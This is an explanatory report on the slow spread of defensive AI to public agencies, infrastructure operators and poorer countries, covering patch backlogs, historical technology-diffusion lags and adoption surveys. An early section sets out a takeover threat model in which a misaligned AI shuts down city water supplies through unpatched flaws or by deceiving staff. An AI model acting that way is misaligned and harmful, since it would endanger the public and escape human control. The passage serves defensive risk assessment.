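# The slow spread of defensive AI to governments, infrastructure operators and poorer states

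## What is defensive AI, and what does it mean for it to lag?

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence used to protect people and systems. Its best-documented uses are in computer security, where AI tools search code for flaws, propose repairs, watch networks for intruders and help staff direct the response to an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes an early success at Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and repaired it before release.

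In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from the following month, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla alone repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

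Mythos Preview was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. A model loses that label when better ones overtake it. The policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Some developers also publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models. Attackers therefore gain abilities that only a few well-funded organizations had at first.

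Those attackers could also be misaligned AIs, which are AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. The takeover requirement is the set of capabilities and resources an AI would need to take over despite a stated set of defenses, and the baseline is the description of those defenses.

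Suppose a misaligned AI's plan depended on shutting down the water supply of many cities. If the utilities had repaired every known flaw, the AI would have to discover new ones or deceive the staff. But published attack methods might be enough if the utilities left known flaws open for months, so a far less capable AI could carry out the same plan. Anyone estimating what a takeover would require therefore has to assume how well such targets are defended, which depends on how fast defensive AI spreads.

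### Five steps from a capability to a working defense

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first existing and a given defender using it effectively. A large bank and a village waterworks can have very different lags for the same model. The delay has five steps:

1. The capability exists: some model can do the task.
2. The defender may have it: the developer and the law permit access.
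3. The defender buys it, or accepts it as a gift.
4. The defender installs it and connects it to its own systems.
5. It works in daily use: staff act on its output, and weaknesses get repaired.

An ordinary American water utility might have 6,000 customers and two technical employees. The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026) reports that 91% of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a former White House cyber official who says small utilities have one to three technical employees, each with several jobs, and rely heavily on contractors.

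The capability exists by April 2026, but Anthropic opens Mythos Preview only to its launch partners and a little over 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The utility builds no software, so it has to wait. On September 3, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidized access to the company's security models, with water systems such as this one among the first in line. A week later, OpenAI adds that it will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its tier for common defensive work, at half the commercial price. The utility may also qualify that way if the town owns it.

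OpenAI approves the utility's application, which gives the utility access to a capable model. This is only the second step, and the utility's pumps are no safer than they were in April.

The next step is buying the tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use it up within six months. The credit lowers the price temporarily, but staff at a utility still have to get the contract past the town's lawyers and find money to keep using the products after the credit runs out.

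The utility must then have the tool adapted to its plant. Code review transfers fairly easily from one organization to another, as Murphy and Stone note, because programmers use a small number of languages. Machine inventories and network traffic analysis are harder to transfer because every organization's network is different, so each must pay to adapt the tool. A water utility also runs operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. A contractor must work out how the machines are connected and which ones the tool may interact with while water is flowing.

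If all this succeeds and the tool reports forty weaknesses, two people who also run the billing system and the treatment plant must decide which are real, which are urgent, and whether the pumps will still start after the fixes. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that access is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use it. OpenAI and MS-ISAC, a center that shares threat information among American public bodies, are running a pilot that provides both, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many utilities are in the first group.

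There is some evidence that water utilities can carry the work through to confirmed repairs. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. By OpenAI's account, teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the repairs without interrupting water service. But this was an emergency with outside experts on call, so it gives little idea of how long the work takes a utility on an ordinary budget.

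The steps also help in interpreting announcements. OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces is a count of permissions. Its September meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states who together serve more than half the US population, but Help Net Security notes that this measures attendance. Counts of defenders for whom the tools work every day are much harder to find.

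### Why finding a flaw protects nobody yet

Even a tool that finds flaws perfectly leaves most of the job undone. Murphy and Stone describe the usual process. A researcher privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer confirms it, writes a fix, tests that the fix breaks nothing else, and releases the patch with a public notice. Each organization that runs the software then works out whether its version is affected, tests the patch against its own systems and installs it. Its systems remain as vulnerable to the flaw as before until the patch is installed.

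Anthropic has been scanning open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers, and Anthropic publishes a running tally. On November 2, 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the model | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledgements from maintainers | 3,635 |
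| Patches by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported findings. The rate for real flaws is probably somewhat higher, since 3,225 of the reports were sent without outside review and may include false alarms. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a stricter and lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who could find only 217 fixes after seven months.

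By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons why the number wasn't higher: the usual 90 days for repairs had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow its reporting. By November the 90 days had run out for the oldest reports, which makes overload a larger part of the explanation.

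Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that most systems were not held back by how quickly fixes were produced. That seems out of date for volunteer projects that now receive AI-generated reports in bulk, but it may still be true for companies that repair their own code. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of its commercial scanning tool, which the company attributes largely to their not having to wait for outside maintainers.

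Once a patch is finished, someone has to install it on the affected machines. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before. It suggests that small teams start with the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which included only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued that year. The list records past attacks, however, so it will help less if attackers start using a wider range of flaws.

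Software fixes go through an extra step before they reach operational technology. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Operators of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to adopt the fix, rebuild its own software and test it. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received a fix.

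Attackers skip most of this because they have no maintainer to persuade and no service to keep running. They need only one method that works against one unpatched machine. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, AI readily speeds up reconnaissance, the search for flaws and the deception of staff. Checking alerts and installing patches are harder to speed up because they involve several teams and a careless change can itself do damage.

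Worse, an attacker can study a new patch to learn what it repairs. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts found at least one operation that can turn a new patch into a working attack without a human. Organizations that install a patch late therefore risk being attacked through the flaw it repairs. In November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH that attackers were already using. A British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

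Attackers who use AI still face obstacles. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026) describes an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruders used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI and seem to have had no experience with operational technology. The models helped them compromise the utility's office network and identify a route towards its control systems, but their attempt to breach those systems failed.

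### The time available to prepare

If attackers get a capability after frontier developers do, society can use the time in between to put defenses in place. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer."

Let *B* be the length of the buffer and *L* a defender's diffusion lag, both counted from the day the capability first exists. If *L* is larger than *B*, the defender spends *L* − *B* facing attackers who have the capability, without the defense meant to counter it. With a buffer of 12 months and a lag of 30 (both numbers invented), the defender is exposed for 18 months. Because lags differ between defenders, a buffer that is long enough for a bank can be too short for a waterworks.

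Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying wide release for a while and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She would use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build defensive products on the best models, and prepare recovery plans. Much of her list involves no AI, so *L* − *B* overstates the danger for a defender who handles conventional security well. Multi-factor authentication and locked-down default settings help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time.

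*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader concept of societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper divides adaptation into three kinds, according to where it interrupts the path to harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defense, which includes defensive AI, keeps an attempt from succeeding. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds, as backup power does for a hospital. By this definition, a town that can run its pumps by hand has adapted to some degree even if its software is very poor.

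Both ideas developed mainly around human misuse of AI. Toner says that her post is not about AI takeover, and that she is much less confident that adaptation would work against it. Bernardi and colleagues discuss two cases of misuse, election manipulation and cyberterrorism, but their third example is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which could happen without anyone intending harm. One difficulty in extending the buffer beyond misuse is that a misaligned frontier model would have the new capability from the day it exists, so the buffer against it may be zero.

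### What the lag might leave exposed

On one view, the lag leaves much of the world using pre-AI defenses against attackers who have AI. Murphy and Stone hold that cheaper attacks will reach what they call trailing-edge organizations, which have legacy software, few security staff and slow patching. They think many of these organizations have been safe so far mostly because nobody bothered to attack them. The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, though they think it could favor defenders later. Aspen Digital, a policy group, complains that governments have prioritized restricting models over helping critical infrastructure operators.

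Others expect vendors and cloud providers to extend this protection to weak defenders, who would need to do little themselves. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a target and its defender are often different organizations. One company supplies the antivirus software, another absorbs floods of hostile traffic, and large technology firms monitor their clients' systems and fix flaws in widely used products. When Anthropic's partners fix shared code, every organization that runs it benefits once the update arrives. Murphy and Stone also accept that weak organizations benefit in this way when they rely on software from strong ones.

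The two views give different baselines for estimating what a takeover would require, and the dispute is partly about how much of a weak defender's exposure a vendor can remove remotely. When the maker of the invented utility's office software pushes out an automatic update, the two employees don't have to apply for, buy or install anything. But the factory password on a pump controller stays the same until one of them changes it.

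## How long have earlier technologies taken to reach weaker organizations and poorer countries?

The most capable defensive AI tools are only months old, so nobody has observed how long the last defenders take to get them. Economists have much longer records for older technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the last two centuries. The technologies included steamships, railways, electricity, telephones, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

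### Two centuries of adoption lags

Few countries recorded the arrival of their first truck or telephone, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the curve of later use. Their model treats a technology as a series of versions, each more productive than the last. Each added version raises output sharply in a country that has just adopted the technology, but the gains shrink as versions accumulate. The curve flattens as a result, so a steep curve suggests recent adoption. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), applies this method to steam and motor ships. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the draft estimates that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

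The adoption lag in this model is the time between when a version first became available anywhere and when a given country adopted it. This definition suits AI because new models keep replacing old ones. A country whose citizens use an older chatbot every day can still lag by a year or more if its defenders cannot get the newest cyber models.

The estimates are weakest for the poorest countries. The draft started with 1,278 combinations of country and technology and kept 836. In 394 cases the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and some of these cases involved African countries whose figures reflected decolonization or civil war. Comin and Hobijn also suspect that their estimates understate the lags of poor countries, because data on the oldest and slowest technologies are often missing for those countries.

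Adoption lags have shrunk a great deal. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. In the draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later it was invented. Sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years after the average country, but the most recent technologies only one or two years after.

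Newer technologies don't always have short lags, though. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Fourth-generation mobile networks took 2 years, but solar power took 56, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure requirements and policy support explain some of the difference. In the earlier draft, too, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%.

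### First arrival and depth of use

A country that has adopted a technology may still use very little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separate the adoption lag from the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology a country uses relative to the size of its economy. They find that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed for adoption lags but widened for intensity of use.

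A 2017 draft by Comin and Mestieri measures how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. For each century later that a technology was invented, the trend shortens the delay before countries adopt it by about two thirds outside the West and by about half within it. But non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones, and that ratio is about 39% lower for a technology invented a century later. The internet reached the average country in the sample within 6 years, but that country then used it less than half as intensively as the West.

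Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use fourth-generation mobile networks at 135% of the intensity of advanced economies, an apparent exception that they describe as leapfrogging. However, their mobile data count people who live within reach of a signal, including those who have no phone. The estimate is therefore good evidence that networks spread quickly but weak evidence that use has caught up.

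For defense, the gap in intensity matters more than the gap in arrival dates. A country counts as an adopter once its first bank or ministry switches a tool on. With telephones, half the intensity still gives roughly half the calls, but an attacker can look for the machines that a defensive tool doesn't cover. Partial coverage may therefore give organizations without the tool no protection beyond what their vendors supply. Of the five steps, the first purchase sets the adoption date, while intensity depends on how many defenders install the tool and keep using it.

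### Why electric factories took forty years

Factory electrification shows that even a rich country can be slow to benefit from a technology it already has. Generating stations opened in London and New York in 1881. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

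In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and History News Network describes factories stacked on several floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a single electric one and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when factories put a separate motor on each machine, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new way of running a factory.

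David explains the delay mainly in financial terms. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes him on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A steam-powered plant still made money, so its owner had little reason to replace it.

Water utilities have the same problem with pump controllers that are 20 years old and still work well. A utility that buys an AI flaw-finder but keeps its yearly maintenance schedule is like the factory owner who changed the engine but kept the shafts. To get most of the benefit, it would have to change who may approve a repair, how often the pumps can stop and what its contractors must deliver. The threat of attack could make utilities move faster than factories did, since factory owners who waited only missed out on savings, but managers would have to believe the threat and have the money to act.

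### Two security upgrades

Two changes in computer security, which went very differently, give a better idea of how small organizations fare in rich countries. Studies that compare countries can't show this.

Web encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic between a browser and a website. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but most page visits were still unencrypted twenty years later. *HTTPS by Default*, a 2025 post by Google's Chrome team, puts the encrypted share at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020. The share rose mostly because encryption became less work for each site owner. In late 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates free and automatically, and hosting companies could then switch encryption on for their customers. Browsers also put pressure on site owners by labelling unencrypted pages as not secure.

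Replacing Windows XP was much slower at the end. Microsoft stopped routine security updates for it in April 2014. Three years later, when the WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service, about 5% of the service's computers still ran XP. In July 2019 the government told Parliament that around 2,300 of the service's 1.4 million computers still did. Nobody could do this upgrade remotely, because a hospital had to replace the machine or retest whatever depended on it.

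Newer systems were also vulnerable if they weren't updated. Britain's National Audit Office reported that most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but had not received the available patch. By the economists' measure, these hospitals had adopted the newer technology years earlier.

Defensive AI will probably follow both patterns, spreading quickly where vendors can do the work remotely and much more slowly to the last few percent of machines that somebody has to change on site.

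### Will AI spread faster?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products, and both from adoption by people and organizations. Methods can improve within months, but organizations change only as fast as people learn new routines and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where errors are dangerous, which would include water and power. They cite David's factories as a precedent.

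The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also argues, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a history of how past industrial revolutions shifted power between states, that general-purpose technologies take decades to bring benefits. He argues that countries gain most by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply these technologies, and that having the best laboratory matters less. If the same holds for defensive AI, a country's supply of competent technicians would be a better guide to its defenses than its access to the newest model.

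The main evidence that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies is the speed of consumer uptake. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by June 2026 18.8% of the world's working-age population was using generative AI, according to a Microsoft report summarized in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Most of these people already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, so reaching them required no new cables. The table combines that report with earlier figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

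| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. People in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI, because use in the South is growing at nearly the same proportional rate from a lower start.

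*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures such a gap in years by finding how long ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does today. We can make the same comparison between the Global South and the Global North. In mid-2026 the South was still well short of the 22.9% the North had reached in the first half of 2025. The South had gained about 3 points over that year, and at that pace it would need a little over two more years to reach 22.9%, which puts it roughly three years behind. This is a crude estimate from four data points, but three years is very short by historical standards.

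Internet access accounts for much of the difference. Microsoft puts it at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter usage figures by these shares gives AI use of about 31% and 23% among people who are online. Better models can also raise use quickly without any local investment, whereas a factory owner in the steam age had to invest to get an upgrade. AI use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's report and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Microsoft credits part of Asia's growth to models' improvement in local languages.

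These figures have some weaknesses. Microsoft extrapolates from activity on its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN adds that the count omits some newer services and that a wider measure should raise China's figure in particular. The threshold for counting as a user is also low, at 90 minutes a month according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026).

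Narayanan and Kapoor objected to earlier figures of this kind. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their objection resembles Comin and Mestieri's distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used, and it applies more strongly to defense. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with homework counts as a user in Microsoft's data even if the town's waterworks has no AI, so use inside public agencies needs to be measured separately. The United States leads in building models but ranked only 21st in use in early 2026.

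The consumer data make it hard to believe that access will take decades, but they provide little evidence about the steps after access, where the slow-diffusion argument is strongest. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints on turning access into results. Better models relieve only some of these constraints.

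AI agents might help with their own adoption, which the technologies in the older cases could not do. An agent might map a utility's network, write the connecting software and test a repair before anyone installs it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If agents become reliable enough for this work, they would shorten the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. People would still have to authorize the changes and take responsibility if a pump failed.

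### What history can predict

History is most useful for predicting the order in which countries will adopt a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that this order is much the same from one technology to the next. General AI use fits the pattern so far. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it correlates strongly with GDP across 147 economies. The order can change, but the change has usually taken decades. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong often adopted technologies from before 1950 later than Sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted later ones about as fast as other rich countries.

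The causes of delay also recur from one technology to the next. Electrification and the move away from Windows XP were both slowed by old equipment that still worked and by the need for changes that no supplier could make alone. Countries short of electricity, internet access and skilled staff were late to adopt computers, and they will probably be late to adopt defensive AI for the same reasons.

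Extending past trends to generative AI, dated from 2022, doesn't give a usable estimate of its lag. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, lags fall by 4.3 years per decade. The internet, which they date to 1983, had an average lag of about 6 years, so a technology from 2022 would have a lag of 6 − 0.43 × 39, or about −11 years, which is impossible. Fink and colleagues fit a percentage decline instead. Their line for developing economies gives about 8 years when they use all 31 technologies, and less than 2 when they use only those from after 1990, which are three generations of mobile network. Even the 8-year figure covers only the technology's first arrival in a country, and a small utility there could need many more years to get the staff and equipment to use it.

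## How much AI do public agencies and infrastructure operators use?

Since 2023, auditors and statistics offices have been counting how many public bodies and companies use AI. Use is rising in nearly every series, but most count any AI, including a chatbot that drafts letters. Very few record whether an organization uses AI for security.

### Government inventories and audits

Most US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, though the Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry is a "use case," roughly one application of AI to one task. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, combines the lists into a public inventory. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives totals of 710 use cases for 2023 and more than 3,600 for 2025. The number of agencies with entries rose from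 21 to 41 over the same period.

Part of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said the agency's actual use had not changed much. The new list included research projects that the old one left out. Without NASA, the government-wide increase from 2024 to 2025 is about 50% rather than 69%.

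The 2024 total is uncertain. Brookings' growth rate implies about 2,130 use cases that year, but Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105% from a base of 1,757. The lower number may come from an early edition of the inventory. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates its 2024 file to December 16, 2024, and agencies could have added entries later.

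The 3,611 use cases also include many that were not in regular operation. Among entries that list a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60% were pilots or had not been deployed. FedScoop reports that agencies had already retired about 9%. If the entries without a stage are similar, only about a third of the total, or some 1,200, were in regular operation. Global Government Forum's count of 1,818 is higher because it includes pilots.

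Agencies also disagree about what belongs on the list. Some entered statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally several times, while others left them out. Brookings found gaps in even the most closely regulated entries. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies had labelled "high-impact" lacked some of the required information about risk controls.

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits central government, surveyed public bodies about AI in autumn 2023, and 87 responded. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (National Audit Office, 2024) reports that 37% of respondents had deployed some AI, with 74 use cases between them. Most of the bodies using AI had only one or two use cases, and 70% of respondents were piloting or planning more, according to *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024).

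The National Audit Office surveyed the main departments and most of the separate public bodies that spend more than about £83 million a year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows*. The survey would not have included a town council or a small regulator. Outsiders also cannot check which bodies had AI or what they did with it, because the National Audit Office (2024) refused a freedom of information request for the responses on the grounds that the bodies had answered in confidence.

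### Business surveys

Companies run many utilities and hospitals, so business surveys provide some evidence about infrastructure. The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services." Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024) reports that the share of firms answering yes to that version rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. A Federal Reserve note (2026) implies that it reached about 9% by mid-2025.

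The bureau then began asking about AI in "any business function," which includes simple office tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The new wording probably accounts for 6 or 7 points of the jump between the two series, which makes use appear to have nearly doubled in half a year. At its earlier pace, the old measure would have reached only a little over 10% by December. Growth since then has been modest. A government working paper summarized by TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

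Another weakness of the survey is that only about 10% of businesses responded to a more detailed set of questions that the bureau added for three months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses those responses. There were still 117,000 of them, but the results hold for all firms only if the other 90% are similar to those that responded.

The European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, surveys firms with at least 10 employees. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 8.1% of them used at least one AI technology in 2023 and 20.0% in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports a rise of 6.5 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, which implies that 13.5% of firms used AI in 2024.

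| Organizations | What counts as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 UK government bodies | AI deployed | Autumn 2023 | 37% | National Audit Office |
| EU firms, 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 2023 | 8.1% | data.europa.eu |
| EU firms, 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 2024 | 13.5% | The Brussels Times |
| EU firms, 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 2025 | 20.0% | data.europa.eu |
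| EU electricity and utility firms | At least one AI technology | 2025 | 34% | data.europa.eu |
| US firms | AI in producing goods or services | Fall 2023 | 3.7% | Fortune |
| US firms | AI in producing goods or services | February 2024 | 5.4% | Fortune |
| US firms | AI in producing goods or services | Mid-2025 | About 9% | Federal Reserve |
| US firms | AI in any business function | May 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |

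The British bodies appear far ahead of European firms in AI adoption in 2023, but the auditors surveyed only large organizations, which adopt AI sooner than small ones.

In Europe, 34% of electricity and utility firms use AI, well above the average for all firms. This could mean infrastructure operators are relatively quick to adopt AI. However, the figure combines all kinds of utility and all uses of AI, such as forecasting demand, and Eurostat excludes the smallest firms.

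AI use in health care is harder to measure. Eurostat's business survey excludes health care and public administration, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The American survey includes health care, and the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that AI use in the sector more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, as measured by the survey's old question. But the sector includes doctors' and dentists' offices, which greatly outnumber hospitals, so this increase is weak evidence of growth in hospitals' use.

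### Generative AI

Older kinds of AI, such as software that sorts documents or recognizes patterns in data, make up much of these totals. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, started from a low base and has grown faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the 2023 and 2024 AI inventories of 11 federal agencies. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that all use cases rose from 571 to 1,110 and generative ones from 32 to 282, or from about 6% of the total to 25%. GAO chose agencies that already reported generative AI, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, so the share across the whole government was probably lower.

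In Europe, 5.4% of firms used AI to generate written or spoken language in 2024, up from 2.1% the year before. By 2025 about 9% used it to generate text, speech or code. The share of firms using the technology behind chatbots was therefore less than half the headline figure of 20% for that year.

Staff often start using AI before their employers do. About a fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, according to data.europa.eu. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms say they use it in a business function. Estimates vary even more depending on whether they count firms or people. TechInformed compares the 18% figure with two other American estimates from around the same time, which found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work and 78% of the labor force worked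 at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be roughly right, because a large company counts as one firm but employs thousands of people.

Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of major federal agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a chatbot in 2025. The figure measures access rather than use, and Ueland was promoting the policy behind it, but it suggests that a large bureaucracy can get a general AI tool to its staff within about three years of ChatGPT's release.

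### AI inside purchased products

Many organizations get AI as a feature of something they already buy, such as an email filter or antivirus program, and official counts record these uses poorly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to list every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial products. Agencies instead certify such uses collectively, and only some have published a separate list of the products. An agency whose security software uses AI to flag suspicious logins might therefore have no individual entry for it, even though AI built into security software may be the most common form of defensive AI in government.

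Surveys can miss the same thing because respondents may not know what their software contains. Surveys can also overstate use, since a manager who has bought a product advertised as "AI-powered" can truthfully report using AI even if the feature is switched off or does nothing useful. Government staff often depend on suppliers for this information. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which the 2025 inventory records a developer.

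Embedded AI pushes the counts down, and pilots and generous marketing push them up. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out.

### AI used for security

Spain's statistics office, INE, publishes one of the few official figures on the use of AI for security. In its survey, 23.2% of firms report using AI to secure their computer systems. This appears to be a share of the firms that already use AI. If Spanish firms used AI at the EU's 2025 rate of 20%, about one in twenty would use it for security.

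A rough estimate for American firms is similar. Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of firms that use AI apply it to information technology. Since 18% of firms use AI, about 7% use it for IT work of any kind. Security is only part of that work, so the share that deliberately uses AI for security is probably lower, not counting AI features hidden in purchased products.

Applying the Spanish share to the 34% of European utility firms that use AI gives about 8%. This estimate is very rough, since utilities may worry more about attacks than the average firm does, and their security staff may be more willing to try new tools.

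Even these figures group together very different uses of AI. A company whose spam filter uses machine learning can give the same answer to the Spanish question as one that uses a frontier model to search its code for flaws. Neither survey covers how many of a firm's machines the AI protects or whether anyone acts on its warnings.

The US federal inventory is no clearer. IT was the third most common category of use in 2025, behind science and administration, but agencies left the category blank for many entries. They also do not have to report national security uses. Counting the security-related entries by hand would still miss whatever agencies chose not to disclose.

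None of the series above covers state or local governments, and hospitals are at best counted together with the rest of the health care sector. These statistics therefore cannot show how many town governments or hospitals use AI to detect intrusions.

### Large and small organizations

Among American firms, 37% of those with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees, but the Census Bureau found no significant change among smaller ones, so the gap was widening, at least over those months.

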